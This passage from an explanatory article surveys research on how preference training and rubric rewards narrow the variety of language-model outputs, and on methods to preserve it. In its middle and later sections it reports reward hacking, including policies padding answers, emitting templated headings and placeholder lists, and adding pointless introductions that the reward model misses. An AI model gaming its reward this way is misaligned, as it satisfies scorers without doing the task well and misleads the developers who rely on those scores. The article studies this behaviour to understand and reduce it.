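At a weight of 10, the responses had almost nothing in common, and nearly all the answers on the general tests were wrong. MODA itself uses a weight of 100, so the threshold seems to prevent the same collapse. Addition can be safer when both scores are on the same scale. Li and colleagues rescaled the scores before adding them and got results close to those from multiplication.

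How well a threshold works depends on how accurately the reward model scores answers. MODA also needed penalties for switching languages, excessive length and mentioning the role, and these still missed some problems. One model, GLM-4-9B, learned to begin answers with pointless introductions, which the reward model didn't penalize. Removing the introductions raised GLM-4-9B's quality score on NoveltyBench from 2.74 to 3.30, still well below the 4.14 it scored before training.

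These tricks resemble the near-duplicate vault that college teams used to avoid the NCAA's cut. But a gymnast still has to perform a real vault, while a language model can produce endless strange text with very little compute.

### When does variety cost quality?

Variety can improve quality on difficult problems, because a policy that keeps trying different methods is more likely to discover one that works. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics and tested it on four sets of competition problems:

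| Training method | Correct on the first attempt | Solved at least once in 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 14.3% | 50.2% |
| GRPO | 23.4% | 53.4% |
| DARLING | 26.9% | 61.0% |

The largest gains came on problems from HMMT, the hardest of the four competitions. With 128 attempts, GRPO solved 26.7% of these problems, slightly less than the untrained model's 27.1%, while DARLING solved 39.2%. GRPO had made the model better at finding solutions it could already reach, but hadn't enabled it to solve a wider range of problems.

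DARLING also improved creative writing. On the creative part of the test ArenaHard, the smaller Llama model's win rate was 68.8% with DARLING, compared with 61.1% with GRPO. The DARLING version's advantage over models of similar overall ability was greatest on originality and avoiding clichés. Rewarding variety may have slightly lowered its win rate on ArenaHard's difficult general prompts, which was 31.1%, compared with 33.9% for GRPO, but the margins of error overlap.

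The costs are clearer in the MODA results. The table compares Qwen3-8B before and after training, both when it answers directly and when it reasons first. The quality scales differ between tasks:

| Task | Quality, answering directly | Quality, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Creative prompts (NoveltyBench) | 4.58 → 5.47 | 4.90 → 3.39 |
| Scientific hypotheses (HypoBench) | 4.03 → 3.80 | 3.93 → 3.71 |
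| Predicting a follow-up paper (PreScience) | 4.25 → 3.96 | 3.79 → 3.68 |
| General tests, without roles | 62.9% → 73.2% | 75.8% → 76.8% |

On the creative prompts, quality rose when the model answered directly but fell by almost a third when it reasoned first. The average distance between its responses was 0.470 when it answered directly and 0.800 when it reasoned first. The training seems to have pushed the reasoning model past the point where more variety was useful. NoveltyBench gives credit for several distinct good ideas, so a model that became more varied without getting worse should have scored higher.

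Some of the other losses may be due more to the test than to MODA. PreScience scores a proposed paper by its similarity to the one researchers wrote, which can penalize a good idea for being different. That can't fully explain the drop, however, because MODA's proposals were only slightly more varied than the original model's.

When the model answered directly, nearly all of its improvement on general tests came from three of the seven, which cover common sense, common misconceptions and graduate-level science. Its score on school-level mathematics rose by only 2.2 points, and its score on broad factual knowledge fell by one. When the model reasoned first, its average score barely changed, but its accuracy on school-level mathematics dropped from 90.3% to 83.9%.

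How much accuracy and quality a model loses when trained for variety can also depend on the training data. In the MODA researchers' tests of DARLING, a version trained on chatbot conversations had 62.7% accuracy on the general tests, close to the original model's 62.9%. A version trained on the researchers' own mixture of prompts fell to 57.9%. Its proposals for follow-up papers became far more varied, but their quality score dropped from 4.25 to 2.33.

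## Can variety be kept by changing the preference data or the training objective?

Changing the preference data or the training objective can preserve variety, at least in small models. Developers can choose preference pairs in which an unusual good answer wins, give those pairs more weight, or weaken training's tendency to magnify a majority's preference. Unlike rarity-dependent rewards, these methods leave the scorer unchanged. However, they act after supervised fine-tuning, the stage when Olmo 3 lost most of its variety. Another method protects variety during that stage, but developers have to prepare for it when they first train the model.

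### Choosing which answer wins

To create a preference pair for DPO, developers often sample several responses to a prompt, score them with a reward model and pair the best with the worst. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) changes only how the pair is chosen. In its method, DivPO, the winner is the rarest of the high-scoring responses and the loser is the most common of the low-scoring ones.

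A threshold, ρ, determines which scores count as high or low. Suppose a user asks for a present for a retired sailor, and the model's six suggestions have these invented scores:

| Suggestion | Quality | Rarity |
|---|---|---|
| Model ship | 9.0 | 1.2 |
| Brass telescope | 8.4 | 2.0 |
| Recording of his old harbor | 7.8 | 4.5 |
| Mug | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Socks | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Bag of gravel | 1.0 | 6.0 |

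The quality scores span 8 points, so if ρ is 30%, suggestions within 2.4 points of the top count as high-scoring and those within 2.4 points of the bottom count as low-scoring. Ordinary DPO would train the model to prefer the ship to the gravel, whereas DivPO trains it to prefer the recording to the mug. The gravel is the rarest suggestion, but its score is too low for DivPO to choose it as the preferred one.

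In this example, DivPO never picks the model ship as the rejected response, so it doesn't directly discourage the most common good answer. It doesn't directly discourage the gravel either, because the rejected response is the mug.

Lanchantin and colleagues first tested DivPO by asking Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to invent people, each with a first name, a birthplace and an occupation. They treated all correctly formatted answers as equally good, so a common valid answer could lose to a rare one. They also added some pairs in which a valid answer beat an invalid one, to protect quality. The table shows the number of different names, places and occupations as a share of the valid outputs, averaged over the three:

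| Model or training | Different answers | Quality score | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama before this training | 24.1% | 0.141 | 45.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.2% | 0.140 | 100% |
| DPO, fixed responses | 20.4% | 0.142 | 99.3% |
| DivPO, fixed responses | 45.0% | 0.139 | 98.7% |
| DPO, fresh responses | 8.5% | 0.139 | 100% |
| DivPO, fresh responses | 54.1% | 0.141 | 99.8% |

GPT-4o named only 38 different occupations in 10,000 attempts. The original Llama's 24.1% is probably inflated, because fewer than half of its outputs were valid and a smaller sample contains fewer repeats.

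Sampling fresh responses from the current model at every training step made the narrowing worse under DPO but helped under DivPO, presumably because a name was no longer preferred once it became common. DivPO then produced more than six times as many different answers as DPO, at slightly higher quality.

The gains were smaller for stories. When asked for five words that could appear in a story with a given title, a DivPO model with ρ at 30% used 74.6% more different words than a DPO model, and its quality score was 6.4% lower. Lanchantin and colleagues then had the original Llama turn each list into a one-paragraph story. The stories based on DivPO's lists contained only 15% more different words than those based on DPO's. Raising ρ to 50% doubled the difference to 30%, but the quality score was then 6.7% below DPO's. These word counts don't measure how much the plots differed.

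### Giving unusual winners more weight

In *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) train on ordinary preference pairs but multiply each pair's loss by the preferred response's deviation, meaning its average distance from the other responses to the same prompt. They rescale the deviations so that the lowest is zero and their sum is the number of responses.

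Suppose four stories have average distances of 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Subtracting the lowest distance and rescaling gives weights of 0, 0, 1 and 3. A pair that the fourth story wins then counts three times as much as one that the third story wins, and a pair that either of the first two wins doesn't count.

Chung and colleagues paired stories that Reddit users had written for the same prompt, and treated the one with more upvotes as the better story. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on these pairs, with and without the weights. Their best model, Llama with weights for both meaning and style, had nearly as much variety in meaning as the human stories. Its predicted upvotes were close to those of the best commercial models they tested, which are now old.

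Five members of the research team also compared sets of four stories without knowing which model had written them. They could answer that a choice was too hard:

| Question | Weighted DPO against GPT-4o | Weighted DPO against ordinary DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Which set is more varied? | 100% to 0% | 62% to 26% |
| Which set has the best story? | 68% to 24% | 50% to 34% |

The comparison with GPT-4o overstates the effect of the weights. The ordinary DPO model was also more varied than GPT-4o, probably because it had learned from many people's stories. Comparing the two DPO models isolates the effect of the weights, and the difference in quality between them could be due to chance. The judges also read summaries instead of full stories, and agreed poorly about which of these two models was more varied.

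One prompt was a line of dialogue in which someone tells a trembling lover that he is now king. GPT-4o twice wrote about a newly crowned king whose beloved reassures him. The weighted model wrote about a young bear prince facing an arranged marriage, and about a child whose dives reveal a family tradition of hunting sea spirits. The second idea is unusual, but its connection to the prompt is hard to see.

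With only four stories per prompt in the data, the weighted model's quality dropped, perhaps because too many pairs had a weight of zero. Setting a minimum weight of 0.1 fixed this but made the stories somewhat less varied. With more stories per prompt, the weighted model was more varied than a DivPO model trained on the same data, and its quality was usually similar or slightly lower.

The weights measure how unusual a story is among Reddit writers, so they won't change if the model starts writing about bear princes all the time. Chung and colleagues didn't test a version that recalculates the weights from the model's own stories during training.

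Preference data can also express variety more directly. *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (2024) trains models on comparisons between groups of responses, so a varied group can win even if none of its members would win alone. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) aims to keep several successful ways for an AI agent to complete a task. It describes versions of DPO that allow ties. Without ties, one answer must be marked as the winner even when both are equally good.

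### Splitting the KL penalty

Slocum and colleagues leave the preference data alone and change the training objective. They point out that the KL penalty combines two quantities:

KL = H(p, q) − H(p)

As before, p is the policy and q is the reference model. H(p) = −Σ p(y) ln p(y) is the policy's entropy, which is higher when the policy spreads its probability over more responses. H(p, q) = −Σ p(y) ln q(y) is the cross-entropy, which is higher when the policy gives responses that are unlikely under the reference model. Ordinary training gives both the same weight, β. Slocum and colleagues' method, Soft Preference Learning, gives entropy its own weight, α:

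J = Σ p(y) R(y) + α H(p) − β H(p, q)

The best policy is then

p\*(y) ∝ q(y)^(β/α) exp(R(y)/α)

If α equals β, this is the RLHF formula. Increasing α makes the policy less sensitive to differences in reward and in the reference model's probabilities.

To see what this does to opinions, suppose the reward model fits the raters' preferences exactly. Then exp(R(y)) is proportional to the share of raters who like answer y best, and the policy raises that share to the power 1/α. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey about the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and training, 15% a basic income and 10% tax cuts to create jobs. If the reference model gives the four answers equally often, the best policy gives them at these rates:

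| α | Minimum wage | Education | Basic income | Tax cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.996% | 0.004% | Under 0.001% | Under 0.001% |
| 0.2 | 99.2% | 0.6% | 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 80.7% | 10.7% | 6.0% | 2.7% |
| 1 | 55% | 20% | 15% | 10% |

The first row shows ordinary RLHF or DPO with β at 0.1, where the policy almost always gives the answer that barely half the raters prefer. When α is 1, the policy gives each answer as often as raters preferred it in the survey.

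Matching the raters isn't always desirable, because some of their disagreement comes from errors, and the policy would copy those errors too. In one dataset that Slocum and colleagues used, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and much of this was probably random. The method worked best with α between β and 1.

Users can make a model's outputs more varied by raising its temperature, a setting that makes unlikely words more likely. But temperature affects every word, so errors accumulate. If the chance that each word is nonsensical rises from 0.1% to 1%, the chance that a 200-word response contains at least one nonsensical word rises from 18% to 87%. Soft Preference Learning aims to flatten the probabilities of whole responses instead of single words, which keeps the best response the most likely.

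The stories about Dr. Amelia show the difference. At a temperature of 1.4, one of the DPO model's stories about a doctor broke down into fragments of computer code. With α set to twice β, the new method produced stories about Dr. Alanna, who was sitting with her mother, and Dr. Emma Hughes, whose sister was unconscious.

For a fuller test, Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on preferences for helpful and harmless answers. They paired each of three quality measures with each of three diversity measures. Their method gave a better trade-off than DPO with a higher temperature on all nine pairs. It also beat the other sampling methods they tried, which exclude very unlikely words, on six. Quality still fell eventually as α increased.

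They also trained a version of Mistral-7B for mathematics. DPO did best on easy and medium problems. On the hardest grade-school problems, where the model had 128 attempts, the new method outperformed DPO by 10% and needed only 84 attempts to match DPO.

### Labeling text to protect its variety

In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) try to prevent the loss of variety during supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning examples teach a model how to write a good story, but they also teach it which stories to write. If most of the examples are about a kind girl in a village, the model also learns to write about kind girls in villages.

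Their method, annotation-anchored training, separates the two:

1. During the model's initial training, another language model labels each passage with tags for features such as its topic, location and characters. The new model learns to predict the tags and then the passage.
2. During fine-tuning, each example includes a prompt, the tags for its response, and the response. The model learns to write the response from the tags, but the training program almost never trains it to predict the tags themselves. Its choice of tags should therefore stay about as varied as it was.
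3. When someone asks for a story, the model first generates tags and then writes a story that fits them.

The researchers trained three small models from scratch and asked each for stories beginning "Once upon a time". Another model labeled features of the stories, such as genre and setting, and the researchers calculated how varied the labels were:

| Parameters | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | With annotations |
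|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 |
| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 |
| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 |

The method prevented about 85% of the loss in the largest model, but only 56% in the mid-sized one. The largest model's average accuracy on general tests was 62.3% with annotations and 62.4% without. On school-level mathematics, it was 36.4% with annotations and 35.4% without.

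Labeling the data during initial training and generating tags before writing both matter. When the largest model wrote stories without generating tags first, its score fell to 7.01. When the researchers added the labels only at fine-tuning, the models were nearly as uniform as after ordinary fine-tuning, so a developer can't add this method to a finished model.

Springer and colleagues didn't test what happens when preference training follows. If that training rewards the whole output, including the tags, the policy could learn to choose the same high-scoring tags every time. A developer might avoid this by excluding the tags from preference training too.

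The simplest way to protect variety during fine-tuning may be to use more varied examples. Springer and colleagues found that more fine-tuning examples made ordinary models less varied, while *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that more examples can restore variety. The results are compatible because in both cases the model moves toward the variety of its data. The second paper used real people's survey answers. Before fine-tuning, three of the four models typically gave two matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as two people did. With enough examples, the ratio came close to 1 for all four.

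### Can a model recover what fine-tuning removed?

Preventing the loss of variety during preference training isn't enough if earlier training has already removed most of it. In the Think line that Karouzos and colleagues studied, fine-tuning removed 62% of the base model's variety, and preference training removed another 4%. Preventing the second loss completely would have left the model with 38% of the original variety instead of 34%.

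DivPO made an already fine-tuned Llama more varied. But it can only choose among responses that the model still gives. If fine-tuning has reduced a good answer to one in 10,000 responses, a pool of 100 has about a 1% chance of including it.

Soft Preference Learning could in theory recover some rare answers because it flattens the reference model's probabilities. If fine-tuning left one answer 10,000 times as likely as another that is equally good, setting α to twice β would reduce the ratio to 100 to 1, and setting it to four times β would reduce it to 10 to 1. Flattening also makes bad answers more likely unless their rewards are low enough.

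People wrote the stories that Chung and colleagues used, so the stories could teach a model ideas that it no longer produces. But the researchers fine-tuned base models on stories from the same forum rather than trying to repair a model that had already lost its variety.

The base model is another source of lost answers, since it still has the variety that fine-tuning removed. Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026), in *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, sample from both the base model and the finished one. The finished model rewrites the base model's answers, and a filter removes any that are unsafe or don't follow the instructions. The remaining answers supply preference pairs for DPO. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) instead continues training the base model on creative writing. It then restores the model's ability to follow instructions by adding the difference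 between the weights (the numbers that determine a model's behavior) of the original finished and base models.

In *CreativeInstruct*, Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026) have the base model and the finished model write text together. The base model supplies words where many continuations are plausible, and the finished model supplies punctuation and more predictable words. Special markers surround the base model's contributions. The researchers then fine-tune the finished model on 12,000 of these texts so that it learns when to switch to a more creative style.

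They tested this on five models. The table shows how much the structure of the stories differed, on a scale where zero means identical, and how relevant the stories were to the prompt, on a scale from 1 to 5. GPT-5 mini judged both:

| Model | Difference in structure | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.366 → 0.545 | 3.99 → 3.39 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.442 → 0.523 | 4.26 → 3.84 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.416 → 0.483 | 4.91 → 4.31 |
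| Qwen3 8B | 0.453 → 0.498 | 3.36 → 3.02 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.466 → 0.478 | 4.76 → 4.01 |

Every model's output became more varied but followed the prompt less closely. A separate measure of writing quality improved for four models but fell from 7.39 to 6.32 for Qwen3 32B. That model also gained the least variety, perhaps because its developer hadn't released a base version and the researchers had to use text from Qwen2.5 instead. Human raters still found the new stories more creative in 70.3% of comparisons.

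### Which kinds of variety survive?

A model can improve on one measure of variety while losing another kind. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* reports that the emotional arcs and openings of stories became less varied even when the training method was designed to preserve diversity. The paper tentatively suggests that the preference data contain unnoticed signals favoring certain patterns, and that training amplifies them.

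Whether a loss of variety is found can also depend on how variety is measured. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) counts only differences that matter for the task at hand. By that measure, further preference training didn't reduce the variety of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers, and sometimes increased it. But the model had already been fine-tuned and preference-trained, so it may have had less variety to lose.

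### Do released models use these methods?

No developer appears to have reported using any of these methods in a released model. Researchers at Meta, Apple and the image-generation company Midjourney helped develop some of them, and Chung and colleagues published their code, but this doesn't show that the companies use them in their products. Developers could still be choosing varied preference pairs without reporting it.

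Most of the evidence comes from small models. Lanchantin and colleagues tested DivPO only on a model with 8 billion parameters. Chung and colleagues used models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, Slocum and colleagues used versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, and Springer and colleagues used models with up to 2.5 billion. Only Sahu and colleagues tested a model as large as 32 billion.

These methods may matter more for larger models. Springer and colleagues compared released Qwen and Llama models with up to 72 billion parameters. Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but larger post-trained models generally wrote less varied stories, even when asked to brainstorm first.

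## Does revising the scoring criteria during training work like revising a sports code?

Revising the scoring criteria during training works only partly like revising a sports code. Developers can add a criterion when a model starts to exploit a gap in its scoring, much as a sports federation adds a rule, and they can do it at every step of training instead of every few years. This has made models' answers somewhat better. But nobody seems to have shown that it makes a model's repeated answers more varied, and the usual way of finding new criteria can easily miss a habit that all the answers share.

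### A written code for language models

Rubric rewards are the closest technical counterpart to the code of points. For each prompt, a person or a model writes a list of weighted criteria. A judge model then decides which criteria the response meets. The reward is the total weight of those criteria, divided by the highest total possible.

The rubrics in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) average 10 criteria for general prompts and 18 for expert ones. In one chemistry rubric, a response earns 5 points for ending with the right product and loses 10 for proposing a geometrically impossible molecule. Some rubrics use graded scores instead of yes or no. *Writer-R1* (2026), which covers open-ended writing, adds up the scores for all the criteria and divides by their maximum.

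Suppose a user asks for a short story about a lighthouse keeper, and the rubric is:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| The story appeals to at least two senses | 2 |
| It contains dialogue | 2 |
| The keeper changes his mind about something important | 3 |
| The ending gives an earlier detail a new meaning | 3 |
| The keeper wakes up and it was all a dream | −4 |

Each criterion is sensible, but one plot can satisfy them all. The keeper smells salt, hears gulls and tells a visitor that he will never leave. Then he finds a letter from his dead brother, learns why the brother always kept the lamp lit, and decides to go home. This story scores 10 out of 10, or 1.0. The same plot also works for a baker, with flour instead of salt and an oven instead of a lamp.

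A story told entirely through the keeper's logbook might be better, but it would score 0.8 because it has no dialogue. If the reference model is equally likely to write either story and β is 0.01, the best policy writes the story with the letter about 485 million times as often.

Like gymnastics scores before 2006, this reward has a maximum, so a policy that already reaches it gets no extra reward for writing a more ambitious story.

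### How fixed criteria produce templates

A response can also meet the wording of a criterion without meeting its purpose. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a policy that pads its answers because the rubric rewards completeness.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found this even with a fairly accurate judge. They trained a small model on medical questions, then had three stronger models compare its answers from before and after training. The stronger models preferred the later answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the earlier ones on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without the rubrics. On a seven-point scale, the answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness and 0.85 for factual correctness.

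This is probably because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded a response for including something. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could go wrong.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) followed the problem through training. They used a weaker judge to supply the reward and a stronger one to check the policy's answers every 20 steps. On science questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 67.5% around step 200 and fell to about 46% by step 600, while the weaker judge's score kept rising. By then, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and all ran to the maximum length.

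Yang and colleagues' remedy is to keep the same criteria but ignore a random 30–50% of them at each training step, so a template that satisfies one criterion doesn't always earn a reward. Dropping about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score on science questions late in training from 50.4% to 57.4%. On medical questions, the gain was only 2 points. Dropping 60% made the medical results slightly worse than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what makes an answer good.

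Near-duplicate criteria cause problems here too. If three criteria all reward clear organization and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried grouping similar criteria and dropping each group as a unit, which worked better than dropping criteria separately. FIG's rules on related skills group elements for much the same reason.

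### Writing new criteria as the policy changes

Rezaei and colleagues add criteria during training, as do Shao, Asai and colleagues in *DR Tulu* (2025). *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), which trains models to generate and edit images, instead finishes its criteria before training starts.

| | Rezaei and colleagues | Shao and colleagues | *Auto-Rubric as Reward* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What prompts a revision | A new set of responses to a prompt | A new set of responses to a prompt | A draft rubric that fails to predict a known preference |
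| Who writes the criteria | People, then o3-mini | GPT-4.1 | A model that can read images |
| Do they change during training? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Evidence on gaming | Examples only | A test on one prompt | No direct measurement |
| Variety across samples | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

In Rezaei and colleagues' method, o3-mini compares eight pairs of responses to the same prompt. Each pair has one response from the current policy and one from either the original model or the policy's previous version. Where the responses differ in ways the human-written rubric doesn't cover, o3-mini writes new criteria. After it merges duplicates, about eight remain, and the training program adds them to the rubric for that update.

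Rezaei and colleagues tested the method on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. The table shows its win rate on AlpacaEval, with and without an adjustment for the length of the answers:

| Training | Win rate | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Human-written criteria | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| With added criteria, compared with original model | 54.0% | 31.5% |
| With added criteria, compared with previous version | 55.0% | 30.4% |

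The human-written criteria raised the win rate by 16 points, but the gain vanished after the adjustment. Adding criteria during training still produced an improvement after the adjustment, but of 2 to 4 points instead of 8 or 9.

Rezaei and colleagues told o3-mini to look for responses that exploited the rubric, and some of the new criteria address such exploitation. One is that a response should avoid "over-specification and over-enumeration". But the researchers didn't measure whether the policy exploited the rubric less often as a result.

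Shao and colleagues trained a model that searches for information and writes long reports with citations. Each prompt starts with criteria based on a web search, and these criteria stay in place throughout training. At each step, GPT-4.1 reads all the new responses to a prompt and can add criteria that reward strengths or penalize faults. The training program discards any added criterion on which all the responses score the same, and keeps those that separate the responses most.

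Without the added criteria, average performance on three tests was up to 2 points lower, and the gap grew as training continued. The evidence on gaming comes from a small demonstration. Shao and colleagues trained a model on a single request for a survey paper, and some responses unexpectedly contained Python code. GPT-4.1 wrote criteria that penalized irrelevant code, and such code became less common than in a comparison run with a fixed rubric.

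*Auto-Rubric as Reward* starts from pairs of images with known human preferences. For each pair, a model writes a rubric, or set of criteria, to explain the preference, and a second check tests whether the rubric picks the preferred image. If it doesn't, the model gets up to five attempts to fix it. About 87% of the rubrics pass immediately. The model then combines them into one rubric for the whole task, which stays fixed while a frozen judge uses it to choose between the images in each new pair.

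With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, this raised an image generator's score on GenEval, a test of whether images match their descriptions, from 0.66 to 0.80. The paper rates its own risk of reward gaming as "low" but doesn't test this directly. It does show that explicit criteria made the judge a little less likely to change its choice when the two images swapped places, but a policy could still learn to exploit mistakes the judge makes consistently.

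### A habit that every answer shares

Comparing responses is a poor way to find faults they all share, though it works well for faults that only some of them have. If all 16 stories about the lighthouse keeper include a letter from a dead brother, the letter doesn't distinguish one from another. Shao and colleagues instruct GPT-4.1 to leave out criteria that apply equally to every response, so it would probably ignore the letter.

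Comparing the policy with the original model, as one version of Rezaei and colleagues' method does, should work better. The original model may have written stories without letters, which would make the new habit visible. The previous policy is much less useful because it probably already had the habit.

Even a criterion against letters might have no immediate effect. Both methods use GRPO, so if all 16 stories lose the same number of points, the deduction makes none of them more or less likely. Training can discourage the letter only once at least one story leaves it out. The policy might then switch to a phone call from a dead brother, much as college gymnasts switched from one favourite vault to another.

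A developer could avoid this by having the model that writes the criteria read all 16 stories and penalize the most common plot. The reward would then depend on rarity, and it would be difficult to decide which plots are the same. Neither team instructs its model to do this.

A solved problem could also return in Shao and colleagues' system. Once no response contains Python code, the criterion against code no longer distinguishes between responses, so the training program discards it. If code reappeared, GPT-4.1 would have to detect it and write the criterion again. A gymnastics rule, by contrast, stays in the rulebook even if nobody has broken it for years.

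### What is known about variety

*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that mode collapse doesn't show up in scores for individual outputs, because the collapsed outputs can all be good. To detect it, developers have to compare outputs with one another, and the standard measurements in reward training don't do this.

Yang and colleagues measured the policy's entropy late in training. On science questions, it was 0.295 with the full rubric, 0.347 when they dropped criteria separately and 0.356 when they dropped them in groups. The policies trained on changing criteria therefore spread probability more evenly over possible next words. But a model can vary its wording and still give the same answer every time, so this is weak evidence of variety in meaning.

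In *RISE-RL*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared repeated responses to the same prompts. Their method keeps the rubric fixed but finds the important criteria that the policy most often fails. It adds these to the prompt as hints, generates new responses and trains the policy to produce the better ones without the hints. Later in training, it stops giving hints. Across six responses to each creative-writing prompt, variety was 5.8% higher than before training. The larger of their two models also improved from 64.9 to 71.0 on a creative-writing test.

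That is encouraging evidence for helping a policy meet criteria it usually misses, but it doesn't show what happens when the criteria change.

### Adjusting a public ranking for style

Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena, is a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes. A user sees two models' answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. If voters like long, heavily formatted answers, a developer can move up the ranking by training a model to write them.

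In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced an adjustment called style control. The leaderboard already used the Bradley–Terry model to estimate each model's strength from the votes. The adjustment adds the difference in style:

ln(odds that A beats B) = s_A − s_B + γ(x_A − x_B)

Here s is a model's strength, x measures a feature of its answer, such as length, and γ is how much that feature influences voters. The four features Arena lists in the first version are the answer's length and its numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. The regression uses the votes to estimate both the models' strengths and a separate γ for each feature. It can distinguish a feature's influence from a model's strength because the model's answers vary from one prompt to the next, for example in length.

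Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against model B, a log-odds of 0.41. If A's longer answers account for 0.30 of that, the remaining 0.11 means A would be expected to win only about 53% of the time if the answers were equally long.

LMSYS reported that style had a strong effect and that adjusting for it changed the ranking. LMSYS opened its post by asking why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low, and offered style as the answer. This implies that GPT-4o-mini lost ground to Claude after the adjustment.

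It is harder to tell how developers responded. LMArena's follow-up the next year, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, observed that recent models seemed more emotionally expressive than earlier ones, and added emoji and positive or negative tone to the adjustment. Developers may have moved from headings to enthusiasm because the leaderboard had stopped rewarding headings, but the timing would also fit if they had found that users liked friendlier models, or if they had not chosen the change at all.

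*From Lists to Emojis* reports that models can rank higher on both Chatbot Arena and AlpacaEval by exploiting preferences for lists, bold text and emoji, so there was an incentive to use them. Other rankings have adopted similar corrections. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced the length adjustment that Rezaei and colleagues used, and found that it made the test much harder to game with longer answers. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a leaderboard that adjusts for length, formatting and loading time.

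These corrections can also remove too much. Arena's *sentiment control* post acknowledges that a positive tone may accompany better answers for reasons the regression doesn't account for. Likewise, if careful answers tend to be longer, adjusting for length may remove some of the credit for care.

Style control reduces the advantage of copying a popular style, but doesn't reward a model for having a different one. If every model used the same number of headings, the difference in headings would be zero in every comparison, so adjusting for headings would have no effect, even though the models had become more alike.

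### Four years or one training step

FIG rewrites its code every four years and makes smaller changes in between, such as the April 2025 edition and the January 2026 cap on dismount credit. LMArena took months to extend its style adjustment. Shao and colleagues' system can revise a prompt's criteria every time the prompt comes up. Their final run used 27,000 GPU-hours on 16 GPUs, or about ten weeks if all of them ran continuously, which is a small fraction of an Olympic cycle.

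Each prompt's rubric changes less often than this suggests. Rezaei and colleagues went through their training prompts three times, so each prompt received three sets of extra criteria, and each set applied to one update.

Revising the rubric quickly matters because a policy can find a loophole and exploit it across thousands of prompts within hours or days. In Yang and colleagues' medical run, the stronger judge's score began to fall after about 240 steps. A developer who revised the rubric only at the end of the run would have had to discard much of the training.

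The policy doesn't need advance notice either. A gymnast may have spent years on a skill before FIG lowers its value, so frequent changes would be unfair as well as impractical. A policy has no such stake in the old criteria, although its developer may have to pay for further training to undo what it learned from them.

Changing the criteria makes progress harder to measure. If the average reward rises from 0.7 to 0.8 while the rubric changes, the answers may have improved or the new criteria may be easier. Shao and colleagues found that a higher reward during training didn't always mean better results on their tests. Developers therefore need a separate test with fixed criteria.

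The criteria also have to stay the same within each comparison. Yang and colleagues score all 16 responses to a prompt on the same randomly selected criteria, because otherwise a response could score higher just because its criteria were easier. Judges would cause the same problem if they changed the code halfway through a final.

Rapid revision also leaves little time to check new rules. A committee of specialists writes the gymnastics code, and coaches can complain about it before the next edition. When o3-mini writes a criterion, training uses it immediately. In one of Rezaei and colleagues' examples, a question about making a chemical from glyoxal appears with new criteria about protecting human neurons. This may be an error in the figure, but if training used those criteria, it would have rewarded chemistry answers for discussing neurons.

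Even relevant criteria can push training in the wrong direction. Yang and colleagues tested POW3R, a method that gives more weight to the criteria on which a policy's responses differ most. Late in training, its responses to medical questions averaged 27.0% from the stronger judge, compared with 28.2% with fixed weights. The criteria that separate responses best may be the ones the policy is starting to exploit. Shao and colleagues also favor such criteria when choosing which to keep, but their results improved, perhaps because they also added new ones.

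Developers can change part of a rubric and keep the rest. Rezaei and colleagues and Shao and colleagues both keep the original criteria while adding others. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in a rubric before training begins, which could leave fewer to fix in a hurry later. This is closer to how FIG works, except that a developer can test a draft rubric on thousands of responses before training, while FIG has to wait for gymnasts to build routines around its new code.

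## Where does the comparison between athletes and a language model fail?

Gymnasts differ in build, training and aims, which keeps some variety in the sport even though no rule rewards it. A language model answers everyone with a single policy, so it lacks this source of variety. Training also changes the model in response to incentives far too small for a gymnast to notice, and text has no table of elements for identifying when two answers are the same. Developers can compensate for some of these differences by making an answer's reward depend on the other answers, but gymnastics has no such rule.

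### Different bodies, different best choices

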